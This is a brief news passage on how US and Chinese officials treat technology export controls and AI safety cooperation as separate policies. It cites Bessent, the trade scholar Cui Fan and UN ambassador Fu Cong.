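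Officials on both sides have begun to treat technology denial and cooperation on AI safety as separate policies. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing accepts this arrangement in practice but still objects to it publicly. In late November its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that all countries should use AI responsibly and warned against overstretching national security and erecting technological barriers, El Balad reported.
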